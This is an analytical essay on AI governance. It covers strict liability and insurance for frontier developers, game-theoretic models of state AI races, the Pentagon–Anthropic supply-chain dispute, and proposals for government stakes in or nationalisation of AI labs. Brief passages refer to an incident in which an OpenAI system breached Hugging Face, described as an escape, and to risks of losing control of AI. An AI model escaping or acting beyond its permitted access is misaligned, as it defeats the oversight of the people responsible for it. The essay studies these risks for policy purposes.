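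The third measure would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or investors to set aside enough money. Executives who underrate the danger would have to convince someone more cautious.

Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage useful work, because developers who receive only part of the benefit AI brings to others, but must pay for all the harm, could build too little. Weil answers that subsidies can reward the benefits directly, and that letting companies impose risks without paying for them is a poor way to do so. This argument is persuasive where developers can cut the risk cheaply, but less so where they can cut it only by abandoning the product.

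### Where lawsuits fail

Damages for near misses deter developers only if near misses happen. Suppose only one in ten systems as dangerous as the one in the clinical trial causes a smaller accident first. A developer that would owe $2 billion after such an accident will then count the risk as $200 million, a tenth of its true size. The court could multiply the award by ten, but it would need to know how often such systems cause a smaller accident first, and the developer might be unable to pay $20 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warnings. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent the large one.

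OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was close to the kind of case Weil has in mind. If Hugging Face had sued under Weil's rules, a jury would have had to estimate how likely a similar escape was to end in catastrophe, with no established method for doing so. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before they have seen how the system fails.

Bankruptcy limits liability even when a court can act, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $1.75 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $17.5 billion. Making the disaster ten times worse would add nothing to their loss. Weil considers this the central difficulty in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, because most of the expected harm comes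 from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that companies' inability to pay matters less than the race itself. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Executives who believe that the race will decide the future of humanity have bigger concerns than a possible lawsuit. Anthropic now holds enough money to pay $20 billion several times over, which supports Trout's point.

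Liability also depends on proving cause. Weil expects courts to trace many AI harms to a particular system more easily than they could trace a flood to one company's carbon dioxide emissions. But tort law cannot hold a developer liable for the competitive pressure it puts on others. In Weil's hypothetical example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and releases a system that causes harm. The victims might win a case against OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Liability can therefore make each developer pay for its own accidents without removing the incentive to race.

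Liability is also hard to enforce across borders. An American court cannot easily make a Chinese developer pay damages, and people injured abroad may struggle to collect from an American one. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that they would sign it. Without one, strict liability in the United States could slow American developers while their foreign rivals caught up. It could also persuade some American developers to move abroad.

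### What insurers can price

Insurance could make up for some of these weaknesses, because an insurer can demand precautions before anything goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers specialising in AI often run simulations to measure how often a model makes errors, which amounts to an audit. It also reports a suggestion from White House adviser David Sacks that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to protect a company's executives from personal liability if the company's own controls had reported a safety problem. This could give the White House accord some force.

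But insurance can make policyholders less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. That is most likely for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already push companies to prevent ordinary product failures.

Very little insurance against large AI losses exists. The largest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Hindustan Times that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, limits its policy for AI errors to $50 million. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a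 worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

AI losses are hard to insure because they can be linked as well as large. Insurers stay solvent because most accidents are independent, so premiums from the many customers who don't claim cover the few who do. If thousands of companies rely on one model, a single fault can harm them all at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).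 RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways such losses could build up across different kinds of policy.

Many insurers have responded by withdrawing. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). These exclusions may discourage cautious companies from using AI, but a developer that can't get insurance can still operate without it. If Weil's compulsory insurance were law, that developer would have to stop or find the money itself.

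Trout puts the limit of commercial coverage at about $20 billion for one company, which makes premiums a weak restraint. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but an insurer that will pay at most $20 billion needs only $200 million a year in premiums to cover its expected losses. That is about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Insurers would therefore have to restrain developers mostly through the conditions they attach to coverage.

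A single insurer might set better conditions than several competing ones. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, makes a comparison with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbouring houses, so the owner has too little reason to pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire that does not spread. Trout proposes that the government require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with one specialised insurer or one that they own together. Up to its coverage limit, that insurer would bear the losses developers now impose on one another, and it would have a reason to pay for safety research that all of them could use. It would also have information from inside every developer. Competing insurers may instead win business by charging too little and asking few questions.

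Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in this market that would have an obvious interest in compulsory insurance but did not fund the research. Trout says that commercial insurers cannot cover extinction. For risks they cannot cover, Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that rise with the risk. Those premiums would in effect be a tax, which makes this the closest practical proposal to Soares's. The main difference is that Trout would spend the money on safety and other public purposes, while Soares would pay it to the people at risk.

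Weil opposes a softer form of government support, the liability cap. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits how much they can owe. This helps compensate victims of moderate accidents, but it also frees the company from the cost of the worst ones, which matter most in AI.

### Who sets and collects the charge

Courts can hear evidence from both sides and seize assets, but they are slow and mostly act after harm. Private arbitration is quicker, and it works when both parties have agreed to accept the arbitrator's decision, as businesses often do in their contracts. But a person who has never dealt with a developer has no such contract, and the developer has no reason to sign one.

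Soares would prefer a broad agreement among traders to refuse business with anyone who endangers others without being able to pay for the harm. But companies would be tempted to break such a boycott, much as developers are tempted to race, because the first to trade with a reckless developer would get the best AI to itself. A developer with enough money or a friendly government might not need the other traders. Soares doubts that the world could organise such a scheme. As a last resort, he supports a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by states, but he is not confident that this would work either.

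A state could compel payment, and critics think the proposal would need something equivalent to a state. Someone would have to inspect developers, estimate the danger, set the price, distribute the money and forcibly stop those who did not pay. Whoever made the estimate would have great power. If an assessor raised the estimated risk from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the developer's bill for compensating Americans would rise from $34 billion to $3.4 trillion, and it would have to close. Forecasters disagree about the danger from AI much more than people usually disagree about the damage from a car crash. Skilled forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, far below the median of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

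The critics add that officials could use the same power against almost anything. At Jones's price, a laboratory with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing every American would owe $3.4 million. Many libertarians want government only to punish clear harms because they expect it to abuse wider powers, and charging for harm that has not happened gives it wide discretion. Defenders reply that people may stop an attacker before the first blow lands, so the principle allows action against a serious threat. But the danger from a new model is harder to recognise than a punch.

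Other critics find property rights too weak. An AI system could outcompete people at every job and gradually buy up what they own without ever injuring anyone or breaking a contract. Because each sale would be voluntary, the result would not violate anyone's property rights, even if humanity ended up with little wealth or control.

The critics are largely right about enforcement. Any version strong enough to stop a frontier developer needs a public body that can judge risk and compel obedience, which brings it close to a licensing system. The libertarian version still differs in who receives the money and what the body may consider. The body could charge a developer for endangering people without their consent, but it could not reject a model because officials disliked the product or wanted to protect an established company.

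### Does unlimited liability lead to nationalisation?

Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, argued in September 2026 that liability might lead to government ownership of AI companies. He told CNBC that the "first line of defence is that you're liable for your own actions", and that anyone who builds something able to destroy a tenth of the world should face civil and criminal penalties, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. He argued that no private company could bear unlimited liability, so it would have to ask the government to take it over. Karp suggested that AI developers already wanted this, because otherwise "every single one of my clients is going to sue". He said he was unsure whether the government should do it.

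Karp has a commercial interest in the dispute. Palantir's customers worry that the makers of closed models will absorb their data and business ideas, and Karp promotes open models combined with additional software as the alternative (Asianet Newsable, *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability*). In July he had attacked the leading developers for charging too much and failing their largest business customers (Axios, *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*, 2026). Heavy liability for those developers, or doubts about their future, could help Palantir. His argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check it carefully.

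Karp also doubted that a frontier developer would ever file to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *No IPO For OpenAI?*. Anthropic filed the following month and completed the sale in November, even though its filing warned of uninsurable catastrophes and, as Sellers reports, disclosed uncapped promises to compensate other parties. Karp was wrong about the filing, but the sale is a weak test of the larger claim because shareholders can lose only what they paid and American law does not yet impose the liability he described.

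Even if it did, nationalisation would be only one possible result. A developer could slow down or build a less dangerous system, which is what supporters of liability want. Congress could limit what developers owe, or the government could insure them for a fee. Karp's conclusion follows only if the company must continue the dangerous work and somebody else must carry the risk.

Government ownership would move the bill from shareholders to taxpayers, who never agreed to the risk either, and would not by itself make the system safer. Weil notes that private lawsuits start to fail as a restraint once the state owns the developer, so a liability rule that ended in nationalisation would remove the pressure it was meant to create.

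## Governments as racers, funders and customers

Every serious scheme for making developers pay for the risks they create needs a state to estimate those risks and enforce payment. Some critics of AI regulation think that governments want powerful AI too, and that putting them in charge would therefore make a race more dangerous.

### The case against government involvement

The argument rests on three premises:

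1. Officials have short horizons. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born, and neither group votes in the next election.
2. States compete by force, so they value a military advantage even when it endangers everyone.
3. Officials want powerful AI for their own purposes, such as weapons, policing and propaganda, and will exempt those uses from the rules they impose on companies.

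If all three are true, regulation would slow medical and commercial uses of AI while military work continued. The critics point to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power plants but still built thousands of warheads. They also warn that safety laws can work against their original purpose. The environmental reviews that American campaigners won in the 1970s, for example, now delay solar farms and railways.

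The first premise has some support. Governments have let public debt grow and have responded slowly to climate change. Companies look further ahead in one respect, because an owner who plans to sell next year still wants the business to have good prospects. But a share price reflects only the company's own profits, and by Jones's figures American lives are worth far more than any company. A government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has far more to lose than a developer, even though it ignores 96% of humanity. Short horizons also matter less if the danger is close. The race in Gan's baseline lasts 18 months, less than half a presidential term.

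The third premise combines two separate decisions, whether to restrict private developers and whether to spend heavily on military AI. A government can do both or neither. And as long as the armed forces buy their most capable models from companies, a rule that slows those companies also slows military AI, whether or not officials intend it to.

The second premise is harder to answer, but a race between two governments may be easier to end than a race among many companies. Only two parties need to agree, and each can compel the developers on its territory to comply. *IAEA Solution* (2022) takes as a precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states with nuclear weapons promised to share civilian technology and the others promised not to seek weapons. Rivals in AI might likewise share some technology in exchange for some restraint.

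However, nobody can punish a great power for breaking an agreement the way a government can punish a company. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a different case against state control in his June 2026 essay, arguing that nationalisation would stifle innovation, breed cronyism, weaken the United States against foreign rivals and threaten free speech. On cronyism, he quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect its existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only way to help passengers was to abolish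 it.

These would be serious harms, but they would not necessarily speed up the race. Stifling innovation would slow the advance of capabilities, and protecting a few favoured companies would leave fewer competitors, which makes developers more careful in some of the models described earlier. Thierer counts slower progress as a danger because he wants the United States to win what he calls a "global race for leadership in advanced computation". Someone who worries mainly about rogue AI could accept his predictions and find some of them reassuring.

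### When a state takes risks to win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when two rival states would deploy a dangerous technology rather than hold back. In the model, the first state to use it successfully gains a decisive military or political advantage.

Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of rising by one level each period. Both states can see each other's level. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

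Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster. The enmity, e, is between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues look at the safest one.

Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, because it makes losing more costly. The effect of relative knowledge is less obvious. Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. Let p be the chance that one attempt with the weaker version ends the contest, whether in victory or disaster. Let d be the chance that a state at level 2 causes a disaster by deploying that weaker version. For a certain range of the other values, there are three cases:

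- If ep is no more than 2d, both states wait until one of them reaches level 3, and there is no danger.
- If ep is somewhat higher, the state that is behind waits, but both states deploy if it catches up. The race is then more dangerous when they are level.
- If ep is higher still, the state that is behind immediately deploys a version it barely understands. It would deploy more safely if it caught up, so the race is more dangerous when there is a gap.

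Making the technology safer can also raise the risk of disaster, because states may respond by deploying more capable versions. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most capable version available carries a 22% chance of disaster, neither state deploys it, and the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If safety research cuts the 22% to 16%, both states deploy at once, and the race's chance of ending in disaster rises to about 17%. Even a cut to 5% would leave that chance at about 5%, still above the original 4%. When enmity is high, states are more willing to deploy their most capable versions anyway, so safety research is more likely to help.

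Chinese developers trail American ones by roughly six to nine months, which is close enough to compete. If enmity is high, the model implies that keeping China slightly behind could lead it to take more risks than it would if it caught up. If the gap were much larger, China might give up. Stafford and colleagues caution against managing the gap on this basis, since reducing enmity may work better. Nobody has measured the level of enmity between the two countries. The model also assumes a fixed speed of research, so it can explain why states deploy a technology too soon but not why they develop it too fast.

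### Why shared ruin can drop out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion. His two states are already racing to AGI, and each decides whether to launch first or let its rival do so. V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, and I is the cost of deploying it. D is the cost of ruin to each state, and S is the loser's share of the prize. A state that launches first can expect

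(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

If its rival launches first, it can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of ruin is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The gain from launching first is

(1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that launches first and nothing to the other. AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, both states are ruined and each loses 1,000. Launching first has an expected value of −460 and coming second −500, so each state wants to launch first, although both would be better off if neither launched. If the loss from ruin is 10,000, the two values are −4,960 and −5,000, and the gain from launching first is still 40.

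This result depends on Tan's states comparing their own launch only with a rival's launch at the same moment and with the same level of safety. They do not consider that the rival might also wait, or that a later launch might be safer. In the example, letting the rival go first is better if the delay raises the chance of safety from 50% to more than 54%. If the loss from ruin is 10,000, more than 50.4% is enough. When delay improves safety, a larger disaster makes waiting more attractive, which reverses Tan's conclusion.

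Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The states in that model choose before a race begins, while each state in Tan's model takes its rival's acceleration as given. His conclusion is therefore most relevant to the last stage of a race between states that cannot check on each other.

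Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that ruin is equally bad for both states. If the loser received half of the prize, launching first would bring no gain and would still cost I, so neither state would hurry. Tan suggests a treaty to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of it for the states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. It is hard to see who would enforce such a treaty once the winner had decisive power over everyone else.

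If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the cost of ruin, D, matters again, this time as a reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the believed difference in safety. In the example, believing that the rival's system is ten percentage points less safe adds 100 to the original gain of 40. If both states believe their own AGI would be safer, a limited disaster that convinced them ruin would be worse than they had thought could therefore make each speed up.

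*The Manhattan Trap* starts from a similar premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and concludes that racing is self-defeating. A rival that expected to be dominated might attack before the leader finished, so a state that races risks war as well as losing control of its own system.

### The Genesis Mission and support for chips

The United States government talks about AI as a race. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. The order requires cybersecurity measures and the vetting of outside users, but not tests of whether people can control the AI agents that the programme is meant to create.

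The spending is much less dramatic. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, counts $320 million in awards for a shared scientific platform and another $294 million on offer for research teams. IFP notes that the Genesis Mission has 26 goals, including cheaper nuclear power and better forecasts of water supplies, whereas the Manhattan Project had one. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports another $159 million in October for 12 projects on subjects such as fusion, enzymes and rare-earth metals. Even the $5 billion in commitments that the White House announced in July is about a twentieth of the $100 billion or more that IFP says industry has invested in new data centres.

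Companies also help the state. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with the department, which expects members of its consortium to contribute computing power, technical expertise or other support. But government computing capacity is growing. Power Magazine reports plans for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory in 2027, partly to adapt companies' frontier models to science. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, believes the country needs to move quickly to compete with China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). So far, though, his science programme depends on the frontier developers, and there is little sign that it speeds them up.

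Government support for chipmaking affects the race more directly. Stafford and colleagues describe how the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States and bars recipients from investing in new factories for the most advanced chips in China. The US government also restricts chip exports to China. These policies increase the computing power available to American developers and reduce what is available to Chinese ones. They may widen the American lead, but they also show the Chinese government that the US government sees AI as a contest.

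The government has also become a shareholder. In an essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer counts stakes in a dozen companies over the previous year, including the chipmaker Intel. He notes that officials used a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with similar power over an AI developer could order it to slow down, but a government that profits when developers buy more chips has a reason to let them continue.

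*AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support. That is plausible, but government support does not explain most of the speed of AI development, since companies were already investing far more than the government and had commercial reasons to hurry.

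### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

The government may contribute more to the race by declining to regulate than by spending money. In testimony to Congress, Thierer warned that overlapping European and state rules would "undercut our nation's efforts to stay ahead of China". The AI Now Institute objects that this reasoning makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic. Thierer's argument could still be right even though companies benefit from it.

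The argument is stronger against some rules than others. Giving the government 30 days' early access to a model uses up about 15% of a lead of six and a half months, and the developer can continue its research in the meantime. A requirement to report accidents would cause almost no delay. But the United States could lose its lead if it halted research for a year and China carried on.

Even then, China might not keep advancing at the same speed. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them too, though probably by less. People who cite Chinese progress as a reason not to regulate usually assume it doesn't depend on what American companies do.

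Rivalry can also lead governments to regulate. The US government imposed strict export controls on chips because of its rivalry with China, even though the controls cost American companies sales. Officials have been more willing to accept a rule's economic costs when it slows the rival than when it slows American developers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that they be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing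 on supply chain label*.

Courts disagreed about the designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the laws. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no good reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

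On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, they thought the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

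The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court's reading may also let the government act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

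The dispute is good evidence for the third premise. Officials wanted a powerful model without the developer's limits, and they penalised the developer for refusing. This reverses the incentive in Tsoy's model, where business customers reward a supplier for making its product safer. If the Pentagon moves its contracts to developers that accept all lawful uses, a company that limits how its models are used will lose sales. But a military customer has a legitimate interest in knowing that its tools will work when it needs them, which is why the judges disagreed about the case.

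The dispute is weaker evidence about a capability race. The two sides disagreed over how the military could use an existing model, and neither proposed to build the next one faster or with less testing. The penalty also did not cripple Anthropic, since its share sale went ahead in November.

Other decisions in 2026 do not fit the argument at all, and American officials have sometimes pushed developers in opposite directions within months. The same administration shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Governments can also use their purchases to demand more safety, and the Senate has a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

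### China's state-directed market

China's AI industry looks more like a subsidised market than a single national project, although American opponents of regulation often describe the country as one competitor heading for AGI. State support is well documented and includes heavy spending on domestic chipmaking and the investment in DeepSeek. But private companies still train most of the leading models and compete fiercely with one another.

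It is less clear whether Beijing has made AGI a national goal. *IAEA Solution* notes China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but China could do that through widespread use, cheap products or exports without being first to AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on use and sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. In April 2023, the Communist Party's Politburo did call for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese phrase can also refer to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Some of the ambition to build AGI comes from companies, as DeepSeek's founder has named it as the company's aim.

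The Chinese state can stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history at the time, two days before trading was due to begin. Public chatbots in China also need official approval before launch. These powers would help Beijing enforce an agreement with Washington if it wanted one. But regulators were worried about financial risk in Ant's case, and chatbot reviews are largely about political content, so neither example shows that Beijing would stop a frontier project for fear of losing control of the AI system.

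China's draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that it, too, wants to keep AI from rivals. They cover 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

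The draft limits who may receive the technology but doesn't limit how fast Chinese companies may develop it. If the final rules discouraged open releases, rivals would see less of one another's work, and a lead would be worth more. The exemptions make a large effect unlikely.

Americans who favour faster AI development go beyond this record when they infer that Beijing is racing for AGI and would exploit any American pause. They could be right, since China might have a secret programme or might change its policy after a breakthrough. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that both governments are increasing their oversight of AI, and that whether either takes full control will depend on how it perceives the risks and on major advances in the technology.

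Chinese officials must make the same kind of guess about the United States. They can read a presidential order that declares a race for dominance and invokes the atomic bomb project, even though most of the money behind it goes to science. As with companies, both sides can keep racing just because each expects the other to.

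## A government-owned AI project

A government could take control of AI developers because it fears losing a race to foreign rivals or wants to end a race among its own companies. Its degree of control could vary widely, and only some degrees would change how many developers compete or who sets their pace.

| Degree of control | What the government does | Who sets the pace | Domestic competitors |
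|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Owns some of the shares in private developers | Each company's managers | As many as before |
| Control without ownership | Steers private developers with contracts, orders and export rules | Managers, within limits that officials can change | As many as before |
| Single national project | Merges the leading developers by purchase, contract or force | Officials | None |
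| Public competitor | Builds its own frontier models alongside private ones | Each developer separately | One more |

A "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, usually means a single national project.

### Shares in AI developers

By late 2026 the American government owned stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. President Trump most often cites Intel as the precedent. The government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government has more control over U.S. Steel, because its "golden share" lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

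In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump confirmed the same week that officials were considering stakes in AI developers (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI then reportedly offered 5% of itself, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Sam Altman suggested that other leading developers give a similar share to a government-run fund (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). Trump later said "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic.

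The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, disagrees. In September an interviewer asked him whether the government should own part of the big AI companies, and he replied "I hope not", BOL News reported.

Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls such stakes nationalisation. That term is too strong for a 5% stake without a board seat, which would leave the company's managers free to go as fast as they liked. But a government that owned half of every leading developer could use its votes to press all of them to slow down together, and it would have little reason to care which of them won.

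It is less clear whether the government would want the companies to slow down. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee with a personal stake in the teams creates "a whole host of problems". In principle the stake is too small to matter, since 5% of a company worth $1.4 trillion is $70 billion, while Jones's figures put the cost of a 1% risk to every American at $34 trillion. But Deutscher reports that the returns might pay for dividends to American households. That would give millions of people a reason to oppose a slowdown, because voters notice a dividend more than a catastrophe that was avoided.

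The government already has a financial interest that conflicts with its strategy of staying ahead of China. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes an estimated 15 to 20% of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China, according to Mint.

### Control without ownership

The American government usually owns no part of the companies that make its weapons, but it controls them more closely than almost any other private businesses. According to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the government does this by being their main buyer, deciding who may see secret information, stationing its own staff in their factories and limiting foreign investment. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also force a company to accept its orders and fill them first.

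AI developers experienced some government control in 2026, when officials shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and barred Claude from Pentagon work. Michael opposes public ownership but not this sort of control. In October he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

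Officials can use such powers to slow a developer much sooner than a new law could, or to push it to do more. Michael said in March that he needed a partner for autonomous weapons who was "not going to wig out in the middle" (WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026)). An order to one company does little to slow a race if its rivals carry on. The interventions of 2026 each applied to a single developer, but the large reductions in risk in Gan's model come from slowing all developers at once. Officials could get much of the promised benefit of a national project, without merging anything, by issuing the same order to every developer.

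### The case for a single national project

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. He considers the executives untrustworthy and their technology a weapon of mass destruction. Distrust of the owners is a reason to take the technology away from them, but it does not show that the government would develop it more slowly.

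The Defense Production Act may also be the wrong tool for nationalising AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Act could let the president control the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government reserved enough computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation in practice without changing who owns the companies, though lawyers dispute whether the president could go so far without Congress or the courts. If the government seized the companies outright for public use, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation. Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost more than $3 trillion, based on Anthropic's value after its first day of trading and the valuation OpenAI has sought from investors.

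Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily and that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might be a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so researchers would not have to become government employees. His main claim was that officials would not leave AI to a startup once they believed it was about to overturn the military balance. No such project was publicly known in early December 2026, but his deadline had not passed, and government interventions that year went in the direction he expected.

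Aschenbrenner also thinks the project is the best of several bad options, largely for security reasons. A spy who copies a model's files gets the model without training it, so the leader can lose its lead in an afternoon, along with any time it had planned to spend on safety. He argues that a private company probably cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, while a government could vet researchers, watch them constantly and guard the data centres. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer already, but securing a national project "wouldn't be easy" either.

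Aschenbrenner also argues that a merged project would ease the race between domestic companies. Separate companies would have to coordinate before any of them could safely slow down, whereas a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety without anyone else's agreement. He does not expect ordinary regulation to work fast enough. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety measurements who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the current model.

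The example shows why someone should be able to decide quickly. It also shows the limits of a merger, which would remove the domestic rivals from the decision but leave the foreign one. The people in charge would hear about that rival every day. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials in that position might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government project would handle such choices well, but he prefers it because he thinks the private alternative amounts to hoping for the best.

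In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). It wanted to fund the programme largely through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so it was not proposing public ownership. A more important difference from Aschenbrenner is that he wants a lead partly for the extra time it would give, while the Commission's wording makes reaching AGI first the goal. The head of a programme created to race would struggle to justify stopping to Congress.

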